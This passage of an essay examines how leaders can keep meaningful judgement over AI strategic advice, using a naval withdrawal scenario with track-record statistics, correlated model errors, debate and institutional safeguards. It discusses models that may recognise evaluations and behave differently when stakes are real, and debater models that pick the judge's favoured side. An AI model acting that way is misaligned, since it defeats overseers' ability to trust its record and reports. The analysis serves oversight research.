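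Even when the method works, it is like a computer-checked proof, which gives people reason to accept a claim without explaining why it is true. That is enough for the fuel calculation, but not for the premise about the blockade.

### Questions without an answer key

Almost all the evidence comes from questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to count how often the judge is right. Ministers are more likely to want help with questions such as whether to risk a war this month to keep an ally's confidence, where the facts are uncertain and people also disagree about what the aim should be.

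*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The questions had no agreed answers, so the researchers could not measure whether the AI judge was right. They recorded which side each model favoured, then told the model that the judge was likely to favour the other side and let it choose which side to defend. Models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but another model rated their arguments for the opposing view as higher in quality. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

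A system with information that the minister dislikes retreating might therefore offer to argue for staying. Assigning the sides, having both systems write at the same time and withholding the minister's view from them would reduce these problems. Even then, no adviser could settle how much the ally's confidence is worth, because that is a dispute about aims rather than facts. But a debate could show the minister that the two systems disagree only about this, and agree about the missiles, the message and the likely number of deaths.

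Researchers could test the factual parts of strategic advice more easily than they have so far. Historians have learned a good deal about what some governments believed during past crises from archives that were closed at the time. Researchers could change the names and details of a crisis, give two AI systems only the evidence available then, and have officers judge a debate between them about whether the other side expected an attack. They could then check the officers' judgments against the archives. Newly opened files would be best, because the models might recognise a famous crisis. The officers would still know that nobody would die if they were wrong, and the test could not show which risks their government should have been willing to take.

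## Can a good track record replace understanding?

A minister who can neither follow a system's reasoning nor check it can still ask how often the system has been right. People often rely on such records. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane found that it stops the body from making prostaglandins. Patients already had good reason to take it, because it worked. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that people also trust doctors, lawyers and auditors without understanding most of their reasons.

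The case for extending this trust to strategic advice is strong. Leaders want understanding largely because it helps them decide well. If a system that nobody understands makes better decisions than they do, leaders who insist on understanding its advice may lose wars they could have won or avoided by following it. A record is also harder to fake than an explanation, because an AI system can write a convincing argument for almost any plan but can't change how its past forecasts turned out. Hill and Blair, who expect the best AI advice to baffle commanders, write that the military has long known that "trust is earned through results".

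But people trust medicines because their record comes from controlled trials. Before approving a drug, regulators usually want trials in which hundreds or thousands of people with the same illness take either the drug or a substitute, and researchers count how many recover in each group. Regulators can rely on the results without knowing how the drug works, as long as someone understands how the trial worked. Strategy has no trials like this, so it matters how much a leader can learn from a shorter and messier record.

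### Three hundred decisions

Suppose a system has advised on *n* decisions and none has failed. If its true failure rate is *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest failure rate that still fits the record to be the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. This approximation slightly overstates the rate for short records, so the table uses the exact formula.

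| Decisions without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failure raises the number of decisions required from 300 to about 470. Few governments face even ten decisions comparable to withdrawing a fleet from a disputed strait. At two a year, 300 would take 150 years. Even a 1 percent failure rate is not very reassuring, because a country that made one such decision a year would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one failure in 50 years.

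A defender of track records could reply that 1 percent is the wrong standard, because the system only has to beat the admirals. If the admirals are known to be wrong 10 percent of the time, 29 decisions without a failure would be enough to show that the system is better. This is a good reply, but such a short record is only likely to be enough if the system is nearly perfect. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time and the admirals 10 percent, researchers would need about 430 decisions by each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to agree on which decisions had failed, which is hard when nobody knows whether a war would have happened anyway.

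Records build up much faster on smaller questions. In a year, a system could make 300 forecasts about the neighbour, such as whether it will hold a naval exercise in June, and the navy could check the system's fuel estimates against actual use every day. A good record on these questions is a sound reason to trust the system on similar ones, but a weaker reason to trust it on the night the neighbour masses landing craft, because very few of the 300 forecasts will have involved a similar situation. The record also covers only one version of the system. The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of release, and a model would have to make ten decisions a day that can be scored to reach 300 in that time.

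### Cross-checking like the artillery

Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, analyse the same problem. If the systems agree, their advice goes to the commander, who can act on it without understanding it. If the systems disagree, people look for the cause, such as bad data or a hidden bias. This approach doesn't require a long history of wars, and it would save human attention for the cases that seem to need it.

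Hill and Blair take both halves of the proposal from field artillery. A gun crew fires only when independent calculations of where to aim match within a set tolerance. The first shells may still miss, so an observer reports where they landed and the crew corrects its aim until it is confident enough to begin the main barrage. People can see that this works without knowing much about ballistics.

Comparing two calculations protects against slips in arithmetic, but not against a wrong map reference that both use. If three AI systems had read the outdated database entry for the school at Minab, all three might have recommended the strike. A second system would have been more useful in the case of the Chinese ship, because a different chatbot might well have read the cargo list correctly.

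The comparison with correcting artillery fire is weaker. An observer who sees a shell land 200 metres short knows how far it missed the target. When two AI systems disagree, people learn only how far apart the two are, and both may be far from the truth. Nor can people run a harmless test in the strait, because withdrawing two ships to see what happens would itself change what the neighbour believes.

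It's also unclear what should count as a match. Firing data are numbers and can be compared directly, but two systems with different aims might both recommend withdrawal now and give conflicting advice later. The cross-check should therefore compare the systems' aims and main premises as well as their recommendations, which requires some of the explanation that Hill and Blair hoped to do without.

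### When three advisers share a flaw

Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to withdraw, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared flaw misleads all three systems on 5 percent of questions. If each system's overall error rate is still 10 percent, each is wrong on about 5.3 percent of the remaining questions (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). If those other errors are independent, all three are wrong together on just over 5 percent of questions (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³).

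| | Independent errors | Shared flaw on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each system is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The systems disagree | 27% | 14% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5% |
| They are wrong, given that they agree | 0.14% | 5.8% |

The shared flaw makes the systems 50 times as likely to all fail together, and it also makes them agree more often. A commander would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that the systems were getting better. Agreement would still lower the chance of error from 10 percent to about 6. But adding more systems with the same flaw would hardly help, because even a hundred would all be wrong 5 percent of the time. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008 when they pooled mortgages that tended to default in the same years.

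### How independent are real AI systems?

Researchers measure shared error with a correlation, which is 0 if two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. When *k* advisers have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is about as reliable as averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test in which nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

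*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.59, when small models made rough numerical estimates. The test closest to strategic judgement is in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where Spiro gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 real forecasting questions from the website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters.

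| Advisers | Average correlation | Worth about this many independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 AI judges labelling items | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 30 small models making estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 3 human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

On these figures, three admirals would bring more independent judgement than three AI systems, although each admiral might be less accurate. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from separate research, and because any surprising event makes all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, which raises the correlation. Spiro tested models from the GPT-4o generation, which forecast much worse than the Metaculus community or today's systems.

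However, models' errors may not become more independent as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Checking whether models agree can't catch an error they share.

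A correlation between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 percent. Chen's explanation is that every model fails on some of the same questions, as in the example of the three advisers. That example implies a correlation of 0.47 between any two advisers, close to the 0.46 Chen measured in a separate group of 15 models.

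Seventeen problems are not many, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them. Models that are all wrong may also give different wrong answers, in which case Hill and Blair's method would correctly call in a human. How often every model fails also depends on the form of the question. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice science questions defeated every model, but when the models had to answer 79 such questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on ten. Questions about what to do in a crisis are more like those without options, because nobody supplies a list that is sure to contain the right answer.

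One likely reason rival companies' systems share mistakes is that they learned from much of the same human writing. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors from before ChatGPT followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors. This comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a human reviewer might share the flaw.

In Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises, none of the three models, each from a different company, ever chose to give ground. If a minister's three systems shared this tendency, their agreement that the fleet should stay would be weak evidence, because they would probably recommend staying even if it were a mistake, while their agreement that it should leave would be much stronger evidence. The minister has to know how the systems usually err to interpret their agreement this way, so even the cross-check requires some understanding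 of them.

Independence is a matter of degree, and buyers can look for systems that are more independent of each other. Chen found that a group of different models beat repeated answers from the best one by about 2.7 percentage points on average, as long as the models were about equally good. Systems that use different intelligence sources would probably help more than systems that differ only in who built them. A government could also measure how often all its systems fail together on questions with known answers, which Chen recommends rather than relying on the average correlation.

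### When the stakes become real

The rule of three assumes that the system will behave in the next decision as it did in earlier ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested and reduced pollution only then. Thousands more such tests would have lengthened the cars' record but given no evidence about their emissions on the road.

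AI developers have a similar worry, which they call evaluation awareness, that a model may recognise a test and act differently in it. A strategic system would build most of its record in exercises, and it might be able to tell an exercise from a war. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Part of its argument is the track record of earlier Anthropic models. But the report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, that misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, and that a model's tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

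In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher.

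The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. The review is not evidence that the models hide bad aims. But its main reason for reassurance is that the models' abilities are limited, and a minister could not rely on that with a system that reasons better than its user. Good behaviour by weaker systems is less reassuring as the adviser becomes more capable.

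A system's record can mislead even if the system deceives no one. GPT-5.2 was passive in Payne's open-ended games but not in those with a deadline. A government that had watched only the open-ended games would have expected a cautious adviser. Varying the deadlines, stakes and opponents in exercises would reveal some of these changes in behaviour, although no exercise can reproduce the knowledge that the missiles are real.

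### How far to defer

Some philosophers think that if a system has a long and relevant record, we should defer to it completely. On this view, which Lange calls preemptionism and traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, a better-informed authority's judgement should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them, because anything less lowers your accuracy. Suppose the system is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and the minister on 70 percent, with independent errors. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the system will be right on 27 of those. A minister who overrules the system in a random half of these disagreements will be right only 80 percent of the time.

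Lange raises three objections. An authority may not have considered something the user knows, and an impressive record encourages people to assume it has. People who defer completely can also get stuck with a bad authority, particularly since AI systems give fewer signs of trouble than a hesitant or inconsistent human expert. Finally, if the system gives only a verdict, a person who drops their own reasons and accepts the verdict has no reasons left to build on.

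A preemptionist has a good answer to the first objection. The minister who heard the neighbour's president promise never to fire first can tell the system about it and then follow its revised advice. The second objection is harder to answer, because the minister needs some independent judgement to notice when the record is no longer a good guide. The third concerns understanding more than accuracy, so it will persuade only people who think a leader needs both.

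Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the system's advice counts heavily but remains one input among others. A user should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back in any of four situations:

1. the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself;
2. there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
3. a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
4. the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

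This advice is sensible, but almost any major strategic decision meets the first condition, so the minister would hold back most of the time, with no guidance on what to do instead. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard for deference, and cites narrow medical imaging tools as an example that comes close.

Preemptionists can also point out that people often combine AI advice with their own judgement badly, as the radiologists reading chest X-rays did. Lange hopes that keeping people involved will preserve their skills, but the Polish endoscopists could disagree with their AI throughout, and their unassisted results still seem to have got worse. The total evidence view is right about what an ideal minister would do, but a real one might do better with a simpler rule, such as deferring to the system on fuel and missile ranges, where its record is long, and treating its assessment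 of the neighbour's intentions as one opinion among several.

### Reasons that citizens can follow

Both these views are about how a leader can get the right answer. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a right answer isn't enough for public decisions. People have to live under those decisions, so they should be able to take part in the process that produces them and follow its reasons. If officials rely on algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow, the process loses legitimacy even if its results improve. Danaher models the argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

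In the strait example, the minister would have to tell parliament and the allied government that the fleet left because a reliable system recommended it. Sailors' families could not dispute the reasons, and neither could an opposition party that wanted to reverse the decision after an election.

Governments already make many decisions that citizens can't follow, and citizens rely on other people to follow the reasoning for them. Few voters could read the models that central banks use to set interest rates, but economists outside the bank can criticise them. Ministers act on secret intelligence, which a committee of legislators can sometimes read. This arrangement fails if no person can follow the reasoning behind a decision.

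Another reply is that results matter more than understanding. A sailor's mother might reasonably prefer an unexplained decision that brings her son home to a well-explained one that gets him killed. Danaher doesn't deny that refusing to use such systems has drawbacks. But he doubts that people can resist or adapt to them without giving up other things they value about public decisions.

The most promising reply is that citizens don't need to follow every decision if they can follow the reason for trusting the method. A parliament could debate a system's record, authorise its use for certain decisions and revoke that authority later. This is roughly how the public comes to accept a medicine. It could work well for scheduling supply ships, where the record would be long and everyone wants the fuel to arrive on time. For decisions about withdrawing the fleet, the record would be short. Parliament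 would also have to agree on what counts as a success, and people who would risk a war to keep an ally's confidence will judge the same withdrawal differently from people who would not.

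## What could institutions do to keep human judgement meaningful?

Governments have rules to keep people in charge of weapons and nuclear launches. Very few of these rules cover the analysis a leader reads before giving an order, so a minister could follow all of them and still order a fleet out of a strait without understanding why it should leave.

### Where current rules stop

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off and an interface they can readily understand. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, and a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or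 mission change substantially.

Similar requirements would be useful for the fleet system, but the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways's reading. The directive also quotes the department's broader principles for AI, under which staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it operates. That understanding would help the minister judge whether the software was working, but the minister could meet the standard and still know nothing about the neighbour's intentions.

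The directive binds only one department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in American drone operations abroad.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with more detailed rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the system's choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. These records could help a reviewer find the premises behind a strike, although probably after it had happened.

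The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the launch decision personally, from a list of options that AI had largely written.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) welcomes this non-binding agreement but thinks the harder problem is the information that reaches leaders. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed, or could feed, into them. An AI error in one of these sensors or networks could shape a president's view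 of a crisis without anyone in the room knowing that AI was involved.

Some earlier wording was broader. In a 2022 United Nations paper, Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The paper doesn't mention AI, but the word "informing" could cover an intelligence summary. According to Shanahan, similar language appeared in a draft of the US political declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

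Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would add little burden. It would help with the third test of understanding, naming the evidence that would reverse a decision, because a leader who knows that a chatbot summarised an intercept can ask someone to read the original. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026 apparently had no such warning.

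### Approving the premises first

An assistant could also treat a recommendation as unfinished until someone has approved the premises behind it. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, calls this premise governance. Software lists the premises behind each pending decision and labels each one draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a standard the expert has set. The software blocks a consequential action unless every premise it depends on is committed. The expert can override the block, in which case the software records the risk.

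Jain illustrates this with a physics teacher whose student scores 85 percent on drills about Newton's third law. The teacher's target was 80 percent, so the teacher is about to move on. But the student can't explain why the forces are equal or apply the idea to swimming. An AI assistant marks the premise "drill score implies transfer" as contested and suggests a short test in which the student teaches the idea back. The student fails it, so the teacher changes the lesson.

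When something doesn't fit, the software sorts the problem by what it affects. People revisit the goals if the conflict is about goals, investigate if it is about facts, and negotiate a standard if they disagree about how much evidence is enough. They see only the disputed premise, the evidence against it, what would change if it were false, and one or two ways forward, rather than the full record.

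This proposal helps with all four tests of understanding more than any other here. The minister would have a written statement of the aim, the main premises and the evidence that would reverse the advice. A new sighting of minelayers would reopen the decision. But a tired minister could still approve every item without being able to answer a new question about any of them.

Jain reports no trial, but predicts that people using such a system would reach decisions of the same quality faster and make fewer mistakes about when to accept advice. Researchers could test both predictions. Several problems also need solving before a government relies on the method.

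The AI would probably propose most of the premises and the links between them. If the AI left out the claim that the neighbour's leaders expect a blockade, the software would have nothing to block. Officers should therefore write their own list of premises before they see the AI's.

Approving premises separately can also hide how weak they are together. Suppose withdrawal depends on five independent premises, each 90 percent likely to be true. Each might meet a sensible standard, but the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent (0.9⁵).

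A rule that blocks action favours whatever happens when nobody acts. If the software blocks the withdrawal, the fleet stays in the strait. Staying is also a decision, and it rests on the premise that the neighbour won't strike, so it should need the same approval as withdrawing.

Hill and Blair would object to the whole approach because they doubt that commanders can verify explanations during a battle. Their objection is strong when the deadline is minutes away. Jain tries to limit the delay by having the software question a premise only if changing it would change the decision and the answer is worth the time. But if nobody can settle the important premises before the deadline, leaders will override the block each time, and overriding it could become as routine as the emails in which JPMorgan's managers approved a higher risk limit.

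### Reviewers with the power to object

Staff who want a plan to go ahead are a poor choice to judge whether the evidence for its premises is good enough. A defence ministry could instead keep a permanent staff to provide the kind of effective challenge that bank regulators ask for. It would report to the minister, see the same intelligence as the planners and have its objections attached to every major recommendation. It would mostly help with the second and third tests, by finding premises and looking for evidence against them.

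The Pentagon is badly placed to do this now. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The office then dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Another office has taken on much of the AI checking but lacks the staff for it. Congress authorised a test environment, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for AI, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for setting up all three.

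The department therefore relies heavily on tests that vendors run on their own products. In 2024 evaluations by an Army corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may be much better now, but Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the programme can tell. They want Congress to pay universities and federally funded research centres to run independent tests, repeat them for each new version, and measure how carefully operators check the output at wartime speed.

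Rosen and Anderson-Samways would put more of the work on commanders and operators. They propose making one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement, and having people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Accountability gives the named person a reason to try to understand the AI's advice, though it doesn't help them understand it.

The Pentagon could staff reviews of every target even at Maven's pace, which the programme says has reached 5,000 targets in a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all once would take 1,250 hours, or about 156 people working eight-hour shifts. Three stages of review would take about 470 people. That is a lot of trained analysts, but more than 100,000 people use Maven.

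Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want AI systems to keep their reasoning readable by humans. This is worth having, although the reasoning may be incomplete. An independent staff can have its own biases. If its members earn promotion by finding faults, they'll find some in sound plans, so the ministry should record which objections turned out to be right.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, doubts that adding people makes a system safer. On American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn thinks requiring a person in the loop creates false confidence and can add to the strain on people already under pressure, and that testing, training and clear doctrine would do more good.

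Kahn is right about catapults, where crews repeat nearly the same task and soon find out if it went wrong. A minister has no such record for withdrawing a fleet, and testing can't supply one. But the objection is a good reason to give reviewers specific questions and time to answer them, because otherwise they may approve everything.

### A minimum time to decide

The advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to systems that must react at once, such as missile defences. ARI cites research suggesting that people understand almost nothing about a situation in less than about three seconds and learn little more after about seven. Some of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers, so the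 figures may not apply to operators in combat.

More time to decide doesn't help much if people misunderstand the system. In 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet in Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds to react. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later in the war, an officer ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer either hadn't known or had forgotten that this would automatically trigger an engagement, and the battery shot down an American F/A-18. The two incidents killed three people.

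ARI accepts that five seconds guarantees nothing and says operators also need training and an interface that shows the reasons for a recommendation. Perhaps more importantly, under the rule anyone who wanted to remove the human decision would have to justify doing so, whereas today people often have to justify slowing things down.

A government doesn't need a law to stop ministers from approving a fleet withdrawal in four seconds. For strategic decisions, a useful minimum would be several hours between receiving the advice and giving an order that is hard to reverse, with an exception for an attack already under way. The minister needs a delay to pass the four tests, but a delay alone isn't enough to pass any of them. A delay does the most harm when the situation is changing quickly, and the neighbour could exploit a fixed delay if it knew the length. The government might therefore disclose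 that the rule exists but keep the length of the delay secret.

### Claims that a computer can check

Park proposes that when AI contributes to an important decision, it should state the most important claims in a form other software can check. The system would supply a proof or certificate with each claim, so nobody would have to trust its own explanation of why it was right. Park acknowledges that a valid proof may still rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly worded question.

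In the strait, this would work for fuel, berths and sailing times. It could also work for the logic that connects the neighbour's beliefs to the recommendation. Suppose the system gives these chances of war:

| | If the neighbour's leaders expect a blockade | If they think the fleet is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet stays | 60% | 5% |
| The fleet leaves | 10% | 40% |

Let *q* be the probability that the leaders expect a blockade. The chance of war is 0.60*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) if the fleet stays and 0.10*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) if it leaves. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.41, so if avoiding war is the only aim, the fleet should leave when *q* is higher and stay when *q* is lower.

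A computer can instantly check this calculation but not the four percentages, and the result is sensitive to them. If leaving a bluffing fleet's position would lead to war 60 percent of the time instead of 40, the fleet should leave only when *q* is above about 0.52. But the minister now knows the central argument of the 3,000 pages, and roughly how much evidence about the neighbour's beliefs would reverse the advice. This helps a great deal with the third test and takes only a few minutes.

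Formal checking also needs people who understand what the computer has checked. Park gives the example of researchers who trained a small neural network to do arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The researchers examined its inner workings and found that it had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle. They could recognise this only because they already knew the mathematics.

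Park therefore wants the United States to fund mathematicians for the long term and to build public institutions that can test leading AI systems using their own access to the models and data. But universities are cutting back. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Federal funding for mathematics rose substantially after a 1984 report warned of a similar decline, but it never reached the report's targets, and the commitment faded within a decade.

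Public testing bodies with their own access seem necessary whatever happens to mathematics departments, because a government that relies on the vendor's tests can't tell when the vendor is wrong. The argument for training people in peacetime also extends beyond mathematics, since the hardest question in the strait is what a few foreign leaders believe, and a government would need linguists and historians who have studied them for years. Even if machines can soon do this work too, as those who would rather spend the money on better AI can argue, a government without these experts would have nobody to notice when the machines' account of the neighbour was wrong.

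### Keeping some work away from AI

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry about fading skills. An obvious remedy is to make planning staffs regularly work without AI. A navy might switch the system off without warning for one exercise in five and have officers plan the fleet's return from charts, phone calls and their own estimates. This would mainly help with the fourth test, since officers who have never replanned a withdrawal will struggle to change one after the neighbour jams the system.

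The Polish endoscopists seem to have got worse even though they still did some examinations without AI, so it isn't clear how much practice is enough. Occasional practice may do little unless somebody tells people afterwards what they missed. Exercises should also focus on judgement, which the airline pilots seemed to lose more easily than routine skills.

Staff would do some exercises worse than they could have, and would learn less about the system they'll actually use. Commanders in a hurry to adopt AI will resent both. But a poor plan in an exercise harms no one, and the results would show how dependent on AI the staff had become.

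A government could go further and keep AI advice out of certain real decisions. If AI gives better advice than people, this would sometimes mean knowingly making worse decisions, and Hill and Blair would expect an enemy to take advantage. The ban would also be hard to enforce. A government might ban chatbots from a nuclear planning meeting, but the planners might still rely on satellite images that AI had sorted and summaries that an analyst had drafted with its help. Shanahan thinks AI is almost certain to spread through the systems around nuclear command even if states keep it out of the command system itself.

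It seems better to reserve particular questions for people. Before they see the AI's recommendation, the minister and cabinet should decide how much risk of war to accept for the sake of an ally's confidence, because that is a choice about aims. The AI can then work out which plan best fits their answer. This protects the first test with almost no loss of accuracy, although AI might still help with the choice by pointing out that two of the cabinet's aims conflict.

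### Twelve hours in the strait

These proposals take few enough resources that a government could combine them. Suppose the minister's government has already trained a review staff, written the software that checks schedules, and practised the crisis without AI. The system recommends withdrawal at hour zero.

| Hours | What people do | Mistake they might catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | The minister writes down the aim and a first judgement before opening the analysis | A plan that serves the wrong aim |
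| ½ to 2 | Three officers and a second AI system list the premises and options separately, then compare them with the first system's | A missing premise or option |
| 2 to 5 | Staff trace sources and call people on the spot; software checks the schedule | Old records, faked signals, bad arithmetic |
| 5 to 7 | The second system argues for staying; five officers estimate *q* separately | A one-sided case |
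| 7 to 10 | The minister answers new questions before asking the system | A summary the minister has only memorised |
| 10 to 11 | The minister decides and signs a record of the aim, premises and signs that would bring the fleet back | A withdrawal nobody knows how to reverse |
| 11 to 12 | The navy sends the orders | |

The minister writes that the aim is to keep the strait open to shipping for ten years, but the first page of the analysis gives the aim as avoiding war this month. The minister has the system redo the analysis with the minister's aim, which takes a few minutes. The system still recommends withdrawing the fleet, but now it also recommends keeping six minesweepers in a nearby port so that the fleet can return if the neighbour mines the channel.

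By hour two, an officer has noticed that neither AI system's analysis included the option of leaving coastguard vessels in the strait. When asked, both systems predict that this would reassure merchant ships, at some risk to the crews. At hour three, someone phones the port and learns that four of the six minesweepers are in dry dock, although the database lists them as ready. The fleet could still return through a mined channel, but it would take much longer, so the fleet must be recalled at earlier signs of minelaying.

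The five officers then put *q* at 30, 45, 55, 60 and 70 percent. The middle estimate, 55 percent, is above both thresholds, 41 and 52 percent, but not by enough to settle much. The premise about the blockade is still contested under Jain's rule. The minister can leave only by overriding the block and recording the risk. Staying should need the same approval, so it would require an override too.

At hour nine, the neighbour pulls back half its landing craft. This strengthens the case for withdrawing the fleet, because a smaller landing force is less able to exploit the fleet's absence, unless the pullback also shows that the neighbour's leaders no longer expect a blockade. If the chance of war after leaving a bluffing fleet's position falls from 40 to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the fleet should leave whenever *q* is above about 0.23. The minister might instead take the reduced threat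 as a reason to stay. A minister who can work out how the pullback affects the decision before asking the system understands the advice reasonably well.

At hour eleven, the minister orders the warships to withdraw, leaves the coastguard vessels in place and sends the two working minesweepers to the port. The ministry gives the signed record to parliament's intelligence committee, so the next government will be able to see why the minister withdrew the warships and what should prompt their return.

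The procedure would miss other mistakes. Suppose the neighbour's leaders decided last week to strike the fleet wherever it goes. The table of war risks has no column for this, and neither the officers nor the second system listed it, because everyone assumed the neighbour was reacting to the fleet's position. The procedure could pass every check and still leave the minister answering the wrong question. The staff might also miss a false figure on page 1,900 if it fed into one of the four percentages and looked reasonable. And if both AI systems shared a mistaken view of the neighbour, the debate between them would make that view seem better tested than it was.

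Most of the checks also take hours. In 20 minutes, the minister could write down the aim, read the list of premises and perhaps make one phone call. Everything else would have to come from work done in earlier years. A navy could test how much each step helps by hiding known errors in the analysis and running the same exercise with and without that step.

### The rival who doesn't wait

If the neighbour's generals skip these checks and act on their system's advice within the hour, the minister could lose the chance to leave safely by spending eleven hours on checking. Any government that adopts such a procedure will face this objection from its own armed forces, who will sometimes be right.

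The delay is justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. If checking lowers the chance of a disastrous mistake from 10 percent to 6 percent, it is worthwhile as long as the delay adds less than four percentage points to the chance of an equally bad outcome. The delay would add far more than that for an incoming missile and nothing for a shipbuilding programme, and many decisions in a crisis fall in between. At hour one, the minister might move ships that are easy to recall, and save the longer review for the order to abandon the position.

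Institutions can also do much of the work before a crisis, when testing models and training reviewers doesn't delay urgent decisions. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this would even speed up adoption, because operators avoid systems they don't trust and commanders use systems that have passed tests they believe in. They would give new models faster, provisional network security approval, as long as a separate test of whether each model works remained compulsory. But the Pentagon can't yet run such tests fast enough to meet the rule requiring new models within 30 days of release.

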